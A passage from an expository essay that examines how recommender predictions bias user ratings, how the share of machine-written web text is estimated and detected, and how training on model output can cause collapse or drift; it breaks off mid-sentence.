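Suppose a user sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives the film 4 stars. If *k* is 0.35, her own opinion was about 3.7. It was about 3.9 if she pays little attention to predictions (*k* = 0.1), and 3.25 if she follows them closely (*k* = 0.6). The site logs the rating *r* and the prediction *s*, but not *k*.

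The experiments give an average for *k*, but people vary widely around it. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the displayed number and the change in a person's rating averaged 0.37, but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals. Some of that spread is chance, since each person rated only 40 jokes with a prediction. The effect may also vary by item. The low number had the larger effect on ratings of the sitcom, but the high number had the larger effect among people who happened to watch the same comedy in the second experiment. This reversal is weak evidence because each group had only 22 to 31 people.

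*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes an algorithm that adjusted ratings known to be biased. It calls this approach "very problematic", most likely because the effect of the bias differs so much between users and items, and recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings. The review mentions another method that estimates from past ratings what a user expected and how good the item is. That method predicted ratings somewhat better, but a model can get better at predicting influenced ratings without getting closer to the organic ones.

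Preventing the bias works better than correcting it later, though it doesn't work completely if the site still displays predicted ratings. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven display designs and found that graphical ones moved people's ratings less than numbers did, but none removed the bias. According to the review, a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on the ratings people gave afterwards. Most of the bias seems to come from the displayed score, which a site can leave out when it recommends films.

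A site that wants to keep showing scores can hide them from a random group of users, as the experiments did with their control groups. The average of those users' ratings is free of the scores' influence, and the site can calculate it without knowing anyone's *k*. The site still wouldn't learn what any particular user who saw a score would have said without it.

### Working backwards from the whole table

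Old datasets often contain ratings but no record of what each person saw. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, proposed a method for this harder case. It takes a single snapshot of a ratings table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and estimates what the table would have contained without the recommender.

The method starts by splitting the observed table into two parts:

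$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{recom}}.$$

$R_{\text{recom}}$ is the recommender's contribution, and $R_{\text{true}}$ is everything else, including the influence of friends and advertising. The "true" ratings are therefore organic only with respect to the recommender. On its own, the equation has infinitely many solutions, just as infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to seven. Sinha and colleagues make five assumptions to narrow them down to one.

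They begin by assuming a particular kind of recommender, one that predicts how a user will rate an item from her ratings of similar items. If *S* is a table of similarities between items, the predictions are $R_{\text{obs}}S$. When a user accepts a recommendation, the predicted rating enters the table as hers:

$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + H \odot (R_{\text{obs}}S).$$

*H* contains a 1 wherever a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. Filling in *H* would require interviewing the users, so the next assumption replaces it with a probability of acceptance that is the same for every user and item. From here on, the model describes average behavior rather than individual behavior.

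The similarities are also unknown, because the recommender calculated them from ratings it had already influenced. Sinha and colleagues therefore assume that the recommender has barely changed each user's average rating or the size of each item's column (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They subtract each user's average from that user's ratings and divide each column by its size. With a hat marking the adjusted tables, the similarities that start the loop are now $G = \hat{R}_{\text{true}}^{T}\hat{R}_{\text{true}}$, which depends only on the true ratings.

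The probability of acceptance could still vary from round to round. The fourth assumption replaces all these probabilities with powers of a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the strength of the feedback. This gives a series:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{obs}} = \hat{R}_{\text{true}}\left(I + \alpha G + \alpha^2 G^2 + \alpha^3 G^3 + \cdots\right).$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. The first term is the true ratings, the next is the recommendations based on them, and the one after that is the recommendations based on those recommendations. Finally, they assume that the feedback is weak enough for the series to have a finite sum, which requires the largest eigenvalue of $\alpha G$ to be less than 1. It then adds up in the same way as $1 + x + x^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-x)$:

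$$\hat{R}_{\text{obs}} = \hat{R}_{\text{true}}\,(I - \alpha G)^{-1}.$$

A standard technique called singular value decomposition makes this easy to reverse. It breaks a table into separate patterns of taste, such as liking horror films and disliking musicals, and gives each a strength called its singular value, $\sigma$. In this model, the feedback makes every pattern stronger but doesn't mix them, so each can be handled separately:

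$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1 - \alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, and its positive solution is the formula that Sinha and colleagues use:

$$\sigma_{\text{true}} = \frac{-1}{2\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

Suppose the feedback strength is 1 and two patterns have true values of 0.5 and 0.9. The observed values are 0.5/0.75 = 0.667 and 0.9/0.19 = 4.74. The feedback has strengthened the weaker pattern by a third and made the stronger one more than five times as strong. Putting the observed values into the formula returns exactly 0.5 and 0.9.

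An analyst with only the snapshot would not know that the feedback strength was 1. If she assumes 0.5, the same observations give true values of about 0.56 and 1.22, which also satisfy every equation in the model, and the series still converges. The two answers differ by more than scale, because the stronger pattern is 1.8 times as strong as the weaker one at a feedback strength of 1 and 2.2 times as strong at 0.5. With no feedback, it would be 7.1 times as strong. She can't identify the true ratings from a single snapshot unless she learns the feedback strength from another source.

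Sinha and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for all their real datasets instead of estimating it, because that value produces the greatest contrast between the observed and corrected ratings. This contrast helps to find influenced items but is a poor reason to believe the corrected values. With $\alpha$ at 1, the formula can never return a value above 1. If a site without a recommender had a pattern with a strength of 4.74 because its users shared strong tastes, the formula would still shrink it to 0.9.

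### Scores for real datasets

Nobody has the true ratings for a real site, so Sinha and colleagues could not check the corrected tables directly. Instead, they tested a score for influence. For each item, they plotted the corrected ratings against the observed ones and fit a straight line that ignores outliers. Ratings that lie far enough from the line get a score above zero, and a dataset's overall score is the fraction of its ratings that score above zero.

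They first tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 users and 100 items, where they knew which ratings came from recommendations. The score identified those ratings well, but less well when there were fewer initial ratings. The simulated recommender worked by comparing items, as the method assumes, so the test covered only that kind of system.

The real datasets were more varied. Jester is a collection of joke ratings, and MusicLab comes from an experiment in which people rated 48 songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

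| Dataset | Influence on the ratings, according to Sinha and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (two versions) | No recommender | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| MusicLab, counts hidden | No recommender | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, counts displayed | Other people's downloads | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (100,000, 1 million and 10 million ratings) | Recommender | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

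The order is roughly what one would hope for. MusicLab is the most useful comparison because both versions used the same songs, and the score was higher when people could see the download counts. But about one rating in ten scored above zero even when people could not see the counts, so a score of 0.11 does not show that anything influenced the ratings.

Jester may not be a good example of a site without a recommender. Adomavicius and colleagues, who took the jokes for their experiment from Jester, call it the Jester Online Joke Recommender System. If its recommender affected the ratings in these datasets, the low scores could mean that the method missed the effect.

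The score doesn't separate recommenders from other influences. At the other end of the table, BeerAdvocate, a beer review site, scored 0.22, not far below Netflix, and a set of wine ratings scored 0.16. In a 2017 talk on the method, Gleich described these as sites with no explicit recommender and explained that the model labels any kind of feedback as a recommender effect. By definition, $R_{\text{true}}$ includes the influence of friends, but in practice the method may remove some of it.

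Sinha and colleagues attribute the rising MovieLens scores to the recommender's influence building up over time. But the larger datasets cover more films and have ratings for a smaller share of user-film pairs, from about 15% in the smallest dataset to 2% in the largest, which could also affect the score. According to *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), a separate field experiment on the site, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, showed that recommendations change what people believe about films. Those beliefs were about films people had not yet watched, so the experiment can't confirm that the recommender affected 38% of ratings.

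Sinha and colleagues suggest that Netflix scored lower because its recommender matched people's real tastes better than MovieLens's did, but it could equally have scored lower because its recommender had less influence.

They also looked at individual titles on Netflix. They expected a recommender to lead people to the first season of a television show more often than to the second, and the first season had the higher score in 31 of 40 shows. Obscure Indian films also scored high, as they had predicted on the theory that immigrants used recommendations to find films from home. These results matched sensible expectations, but nobody compared them with a record of what Netflix had recommended.

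### The case against the assumptions

In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one of the six reviewers called the task "an ill-posed problem", meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. The reviewer also found the assumptions needed to solve it strong and somewhat unrealistic. The model assumes that recommenders work by comparing items, but not all popular ones did at the time. It also uses a single probability of acceptance, which implies that everyone follows recommendations in the same way. The joke experiment is evidence against this, since some people's ratings followed the displayed numbers closely and others' hardly at all. The experiment also suggests that people usually move only part of the way towards a prediction, whereas in the model an accepted recommendation determines the whole rating.

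Another reviewer accepted that a solution needs assumptions like these, and that the method is very hard to evaluate without true ratings to compare with. Several reviewers asked what the corrected ratings were for, and whether they would improve recommendations. Gleich still listed that as an open question in the 2017 talk.

Sinha and colleagues report in their abstract that people's intrinsic preferences can be recovered from one snapshot, but in the text they call the true table "a convenient fiction" that stands for an idealized, undisturbed version of the ratings. Gleich was blunter in the talk, saying on one slide that this recovery is impossible, then arguing on the next ones that strong models can still be useful. On the evidence so far, their model is more useful for flagging datasets and items that feedback may have affected than for restoring anyone's original opinions.

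A company that runs its own recommender has less need for such a model. One of the reviewers asked whether such a company would lack the information that the method does without. It would have most of that information, because it can log what it recommended and which predictions it displayed. The company could also use those logs to test directly whether the score finds the right ratings, another question that Gleich listed as open. But the logs would not contain the ratings people would have given without the predictions.

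## How well can machine-written text be measured and picked out?

A company can log what its own recommender displayed, but nobody keeps such a log for the web. When someone pastes two paragraphs from a chatbot into a forum, the crawler that later collects the thread doesn't record that a model wrote them. A developer who wants to know which parts of the next model's training data are machine-written has to infer it from the wording.

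The developer may want to know what share of a large collection is machine-written, or whether a single page is. A detector that is often wrong about single pages can still give a good estimate of the share if someone has measured how often it is wrong.

### From flagged pages to a share

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate *f* is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. If a fraction *p* of the pages is machine-written, the flagged fraction *F* is made up of correct flags and false ones:

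$$F = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Solving for *p* gives the corrected share:

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 20% of the pages in a collection, and it catches 85% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.20 − 0.01)/(0.85 − 0.01), or 22.6%. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, and rates measured on a test set may not hold on real pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector called Open Pangram to a cut-off at which it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a test set. When they ran it on web pages from before 2022, when very little online text came from language models, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. A newer commercial detector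 from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors and not early machine text.

False positives matter most when machine-written text is rare. If a detector with 72% sensitivity flags 5% of a collection, the estimated machine-written share, corrected for detector errors, is 5.6% with a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 0.7% with a rate of 4.5%.

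Sensitivity is also easy to overstate. Open Pangram's training data included texts from one of the collections that Visokay and colleagues used for testing. Its measured sensitivity to fully machine-written English text was 90% with that collection included and 72.5% without it. Using the higher figure would have made the estimated share about a fifth too low.

An analyst can also count words instead of using a detector. Visokay and colleagues describe work by Liang and colleagues that uses shifts in word frequencies to infer how much scientific writing language models have modified. In a simplified version, if a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of machine-written ones, and 3% of this year's abstracts contain it, then a fifth of this year's abstracts are machine-written. But people may pick up the word from chatbots and use it in their own writing, which would make the estimate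 too high.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. The snapshots were taken between January 2019 and August 2026. A page counts as machine-written if a language model generated or revised its text. The researchers used pre-2022 pages to estimate false-positive rates separately by language, length, type of site and how well other sites link to it. They estimated sensitivity from collections of text with known authorship.

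An estimated 24% of pages were machine-written in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that.

The share of machine-written pages also varies with how central a site is in the network of links. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages were machine-written. In the least central group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, the figure was 27.5%. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021, which is only somewhat more than their share of all pages, about 70%. A developer who trains only on well-linked sites would reduce the share of machine-written text by about half but would not eliminate it.

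The share also varied by language and type of site. It was 32.8% on pages in English only and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

The narrow interval around 24% depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the web pages themselves. Nobody has a sample of current web pages with known authorship, so the detector's sensitivity has to be estimated from other collections. If a detector starts flagging more pages, the cause could be more machine-written text or newer models whose text is easier to detect. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that they can distinguish these explanations only through their prior assumptions. Their model lets sensitivity change once, after 2021, and then holds it constant, so part of the recent acceleration could come from a later change in how detectable the text is. The estimate for other languages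 is weaker still, because Open Pangram detected only 36% of machine-written text in the non-English test collection, which covers eight languages and contains output from models of about 2023.

A second detector, Binoculars, was run on the pages containing English but added little. It had caught 73% of the English machine text in one standard benchmark. But in the model fitted to the web pages, its sensitivity was about the same as its false-positive rate, so its flags gave almost no information about whether a person or a machine wrote a page. The 24% figure therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram.

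The estimate leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, pages behind logins and many of the major social media platforms. It also treats a thread of comments as one document. These limits matter for anyone interested in preferences, because people often say what they like in short comments and reviews.

### Why other estimates differ

Other studies' estimates of how much web text is machine-written range from 10% to more than a third. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, and over a third of those published after the launch of ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive to study websites published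 between 2022 and 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they sampled sites from each of 33 months and found that about 35% of new sites were fully or partly machine-written by mid-2025.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Corrected for detector error | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new | August 2026 | Yes | 24% |
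| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new | August 2026 | Yes | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new | July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published after ChatGPT | July 2026 | No | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | No | 35% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the age of the pages. A snapshot of the web includes many pages written before chatbots existed, which lower the machine-written share. Pew's two figures are consistent if roughly a quarter of the pages in its sample were published after ChatGPT's release. The relevant figure for a developer depends on the training set. A developer adding only this year's pages to an older collection can expect a share closer to that for new pages.

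Pew found that 10% of English pages were machine-written, while Visokay and colleagues found 33%, using the same archive and detector a month apart. Both figures cover pages of all ages, so age does not explain the gap. Different cut-offs for flagging a page are probably one reason. Pew's analysis flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 5.2% of the English .com pages in their sample from before 2022. A stricter cut-off reduces false positives but misses more machine-written text, and Pew did not correct for what it missed. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the two results would agree if Pew's version of the detector caught only about 28% of machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues measured a much higher rate of 72% at their own cut-off, but that was for fully machine-written text, and pages that a model only edited are harder to catch. The studies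 may also have included different kinds of pages. Until someone measures how much machine-written text the detector catches on current web pages with known authors, a share well below 33% for English remains plausible.

The studies also differ in how much editing by a model makes a page count as machine-written. Pew looked for pages that a model wrote or "substantially edited", whereas Visokay and colleagues aimed to count any revision. The detectors differ in this too. Of 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%.

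### How detectors judge a single text

Binoculars relies on language models' tendency to choose likely words. A model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how unlikely the tokens are on average, and it is usually lower for machine-written text than for human text.

Perplexity alone is misleading because some subjects are more surprising than others. A chatbot's explanation of an obscure tax rule may contain more unlikely words than a person's remark about the weather. Binoculars therefore compares the text's surprise with the amount that a language model would be expected to produce at the same points. It uses two related models. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that they assign to the next token, the score is

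$$B = \frac{-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i \sum_w q(w \mid x_{<i}) \log p(w \mid x_{<i})}.$$

The numerator adds up the surprise of the tokens $x_i$ that the author used. The denominator adds up the average surprise of the tokens *w* that the other model would generate in the same places. Suppose the tax explanation and the remark about the weather both have an average surprise of 3.0, but the expected surprise is 3.75 for the tax explanation and 3.0 for the remark. Their scores are then 0.8 and 1.0. The tax explanation's lower score suggests that a machine wrote it, although perplexity alone could not tell the two texts apart. Binoculars needs no training on labelled examples, so researchers call it a zero-shot detector.

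Trained classifiers such as Pangram instead learn from labelled examples to distinguish human, machine-edited and machine-written text. Open Pangram is a small language model adapted in this way. A classifier can pick up many cues besides predictability, but some may be specific to the training examples. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers on answers to questions. On new answers from the same collection, every classifier had an AUC of at least 0.994, meaning it almost always ranked a machine-written answer above a human one. All five did worse when the subject matter changed.

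The two methods also make different mistakes. On English pages from before 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest pages and 1.3% of the longest, while Open Pangram flagged 3.7% and 5.9%. Visokay and colleagues found that the two detectors' false positives were almost perfectly independent. A developer who removed only the pages both detectors flagged would therefore lose very little human text, but would keep every machine-written page that either one missed.

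### Human text that a model has rewritten

Most tests compare text that a person wrote with text that a model generated from scratch, but people often use chatbots in other ways, such as to improve a draft they wrote. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether detectors can handle these cases. It starts with 1,800 human texts, a mixture of news, stories and web pages. Four small open models produced three more versions of each: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own text. Perrone and Romano then set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human originals.

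| Detector | Generated by the model | Generated, then rewritten by the model | Written by a person, then rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR (trained) | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Two older trained classifiers caught less than 3% of every kind of text. The other three still recognised most machine text after a second pass through the model, but missed most human text after a single pass. Traces of the original author's writing seem to survive the rewrite. The comparison is imperfect because the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own. The four models are also small (3 to 9 billion parameters), so the percentages may not apply to text from the chatbots most people use.

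Much larger models now do this job better than the detectors in that test. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a document and asked who had written it. The models had no web access and no examples to compare it with. The best models were tested on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as the latest commercial version of Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none.

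GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 81% to 83% of the human-written documents that a model had rewritten or polished. ProseLens, a trained detector, flagged 46% of them. The edits changed only about 2% of the words in some of these documents, so many of the misses may be texts that most people would still call human. Pangram was not scored on this group because it is designed to ignore light edits.

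This ability is recent. Older models such as GPT-4o-mini did much worse than trained classifiers when Baidya and colleagues prompted them to detect machine-written text.

The near-zero false-positive rates come from carefully chosen text. Desai and colleagues left out non-English text and documents whose human authorship they doubted, such as old web pages with machine-written summaries attached. They also tested 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows whether people wrote all of those articles, so some of these flags may be correct.

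### Whose ideas, and which model's words?

Removing every page with machine-written prose would also remove people's own opinions. For example, a tenant might write an angry note about her landlord and ask a chatbot to tidy it up before she posts it. A developer who wants to learn what tenants care about may want to keep the note, because the complaint is still hers even though the chatbot wrote the sentences.

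Desai and colleagues therefore asked the models to judge a text's ideas (what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order) separately from its prose. When a model had written or polished a person's ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon recognised the ideas as human 97% to 98% of the time. When people had retold a model's story in their own words, they recognised the ideas as a machine's only 62% to 72% of the time, though the test had just 50 such stories. These retold stories are the more worrying case for recovering organic data, because they would pass a test of their prose even though a model supplied the content.

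Even a perfect judge of prose and ideas would detect only who or what wrote a text. It would miss a shift in preferences in a note that the tenant wrote entirely herself.

A developer may also need to know which model wrote a text, since data can be organic with respect to one company's models but not another's. In a separate test with new texts from 34 models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text by a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, which would make sense if Kimi K3's developer had trained it on Claude's outputs. Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A large company could thus probably find much of its own models' writing on the web, but it could not tell which generation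 of model had produced it.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Detectors fail partly because of how they work, but there is also a limit that no detector can exceed. Imagine a list of every text that a given detector would flag. Its sensitivity is the chance that a text from a model is on the list, and its false-positive rate is the chance that a text from a person is. The total variation distance between the two sources, written TV, is the largest difference between these chances that any list could achieve. It follows that

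$$s - f \le TV.$$

If the distance is 0.1, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of machine-written texts. Sadasivan and colleagues derived the corresponding limit on the AUC in 2023:

$$\text{AUC} \le \tfrac12 + TV - \tfrac{TV^2}{2}.$$

"Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" argues that detection must become unreliable as language models' text approaches human text. When the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, a detector's AUC cannot exceed 0.595, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

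The argument is correct, but it does not measure how close human and machine text have come. The distance between them is at least a detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's results put that distance at 0.97 or more for the fully machine-written texts in its test, and at 0.8 or more for the edited human ones. So on ordinary text, current models are far from the point at which detection becomes impossible, and zero-shot detectors do poorly on rewritten text more because of their own weaknesses than because of this limit. Several studies cited by Perrone and Romano found that deliberate evasion can make detection much harder.

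Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues, also in 2023, that many samples from one source can restore detectability. The detector that catches only 11% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones is nearly useless on a single forum post. But suppose an account has 50 posts, all by a person or all by a model, and the analyst labels the account a machine if the detector flags at least three posts. This rule catches 92% of machine accounts and wrongly flags about 1.4% of human ones. The same reasoning works for any distance above zero, although a smaller distance requires more posts.

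The calculation treats each post as independent evidence, an assumption that can fail badly on real websites. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's false positives cluster within sites, probably because the detector reacts to a site's template. A template that triggers one false flag may trigger 50, and pooling those pages would make the analyst confident in a mistake. Pooling also doesn't help with people who use a chatbot for only some of their posts.

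Large samples also make it easier to estimate the share of machine-written pages than to judge a single page. With the same weak detector and a true share of 24%, 100,000 pages are enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point, if the analyst knows both error rates exactly. If she believes the false-positive rate is 1.5% when it is really 1%, her estimate falls from 24% to 20%, and adding more pages won't correct it.

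### What a filter leaves behind

A developer who removes every flagged page from a training set still keeps the machine-written pages that the detector missed. Their share of the remaining text is

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

In a collection of 1,000 pages, of which 240 are machine-written, in line with the estimate for August 2026, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate keeps about 752 of the 760 human pages. If it catches 92% of the machine-written pages, 19 remain, or 2.5% of the kept text. If it catches only 23%, 185 remain, or about 20% of the kept text, down only slightly from 24% before filtering. The 92% and 23% are the average detection rates of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on Perrone and Romano's directly generated and rewritten texts, respectively.

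| Sensitivity | Basis for the figure | Machine-written share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Zero-shot detectors on directly generated text | 2.5% |
| 82% | Frontier models on human text that a model edited | 5.4% |
| 72% | Open Pangram on directly generated English text | 8.2% |
| 23% | Zero-shot detectors on rewritten human text | 20% |

The web contains both directly generated and rewritten text, in proportions that none of these studies measured. With equal amounts of each, the zero-shot detectors would catch about 58% overall and leave about 12%. The mixture also affects estimates of how much text is machine-written. In the example at the start, flagging 20% of pages implied a true share of 22.6% because the detector caught 85% of machine-written text. If it caught only 58%, the true share would be a third. Rewritten text can therefore lead people to underestimate the share of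 machine-written text and overestimate how well the filter removes it.

Cost makes it hard to use the best detectors on a whole training set. Desai and colleagues report that checking 1,000 documents at standard prices costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages that are long enough to check. If those pages are about as long as the test documents, checking one snapshot with Sol would cost around $43 million. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second, so a hundred copies could check a snapshot in about six days. A developer might use a cheap detector on everything and a frontier model on the uncertain cases, or rely more on text archived before 2022, which predates modern chatbots.

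Filtering also removes human text, and does so unevenly. At the cut-off that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram would discard more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages, compared with 4.5% of English ones. Among the English pages, it wrongly flagged 7.9% on the most central sites and about 2.7% on the least central. Perrone and Romano point to evidence that detectors have been biased against people writing in English as a second language. If these people also have different opinions from others, the filtered collection misrepresents what people think, even if humans wrote every remaining page.

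This is the same selection problem as in film ratings, and weighting can correct part of it. If a detector wrongly removes 28.5% of human-written bilingual pages, each remaining one can be given a weight of 1/0.715, or about 1.4. The weights restore the balance between groups of pages but not the balance of styles within a group. If the detector always flags a certain style, the training set will have no pages in that style to weight.

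## What does the remaining machine-written text do to the next model?

In the 1,000-page example, the training set was still between 2.5% and 20% machine-written after filtering. The next model learns from that text and writes more of its own, some of which enters later training sets. Over many rounds, the models could lose accuracy and variety, a decline called model collapse. They could also keep writing well but drift away from what people think and want. Most experiments have measured collapse, although drift matters more for alignment.

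### Why copying reduces variety

Take the lengths of 100 forum posts and fit a normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and variance. Draw 100 new numbers from that distribution, discard the old ones, fit again and repeat. With *n* numbers and the usual unbiased estimate, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \sigma^2_t \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}.$$

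The factor is a chi-squared random number divided by its own mean, so it averages exactly 1. The variance still shrinks because the factors multiply. If one round cuts the variance by half and the next raises it by half, the changes average zero, but the variance ends at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its original value. With samples of 100 numbers, the variance typically falls by about 1% a round, to 36% of its original value after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 500. Nothing corrects the loss, since each fit uses only the latest sample.

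The best-known statement of the problem is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It proves that the variance in this procedure falls to zero with probability 1, while the fitted distribution moves arbitrarily far from the original.

Opinions can disappear in the same way. If one post in 100 takes an unusual view, a random sample of 100 posts will miss it 37% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample will never express the view, and neither will its successors. After enough generations, every post takes the same view. The chance that a view becomes the only one left equals its original share, so a view that starts in 10% of posts takes over in one run out of ten and vanishes in the rest.

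Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. When later generations received none of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points; the model trained on real text had scored 34. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

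The way OPT-125m chose words probably made the damage worse. It used beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation overall and tends to produce repetitive text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared several methods over nine rounds of training on model output. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 78 with beam search, but only to 48 when it sampled from the 50 likeliest tokens. The perplexity of SmolLM2, a newer small model, rose from 13.4 to 88.9 with beam search, but only to 14.8 when it sampled from all tokens.

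### Adding new text to the old

New web pages usually add to the old ones rather than replace them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the training data with adding to it. The researchers trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, the error on held-out stories rose. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories too, the error stayed level or fell. Having more text explained only part of this benefit, because models trained on an equally large set of only machine-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

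GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment, so it tested whether models stay close to their starting data, regardless of who or what wrote it. In a separate test on photographs of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and later models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

For the normal distribution, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, calculated how much variance survives. If every round adds *n* new numbers and the next fit uses the whole collection, the average variance settles at

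$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 numbers a round, this is 98.4% of the original. Each new batch is a smaller share of the collection than the one before, so round *t* removes only about $1/(nt^2)$ of the variance, and the losses add up to a finite total.

This result requires training on a collection that never stops growing. Kazdan and colleagues also trained on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection. Errors were higher than with the full collection, but they usually levelled off. In the same study, a little synthetic data helped when real data were scarce, but any amount hurt when real data were plentiful. Drayson and colleagues, who also limited the size of the training set, found that including text from earlier generations made no significant difference.

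Keeping the old text also does less to stop a consistent bias than to stop random loss. Suppose half of all human posts recommend compromise, and each model recommends it 5 percentage points more often than its training text does. If new posts replace the old ones, every post recommends compromise after ten rounds. If the old posts are kept and each round adds a batch of equal size, the share recommending compromise reaches 60% after ten rounds and keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If each round instead uses a new collection that is 76% human, like the web in August 2026, the share settles at 51.6%. A continuing supply of human text therefore limits the drift better than an archive that later text gradually outweighs, provided the people writing the new text have not picked up the bias themselves.

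### How little human text is enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that, for exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models, adding one outside data point in each round of training can prevent collapse, however many machine-generated points accompany it. King's College London's announcement of the published study, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), describes this as working in all cases, though it notes that the models are much simpler than language models. Jangjoo and colleagues write more cautiously that the effect depends on the model and the outside data.

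Preventing collapse in this sense does not mean that the model matches what people think. Suppose each text either recommends compromise or doesn't, and a fraction *q* of human texts do. Every round adds *m* new human texts to a very large number of machine-written ones. Applied to this case, their formula gives the long-run distribution of the model's own share *p*:

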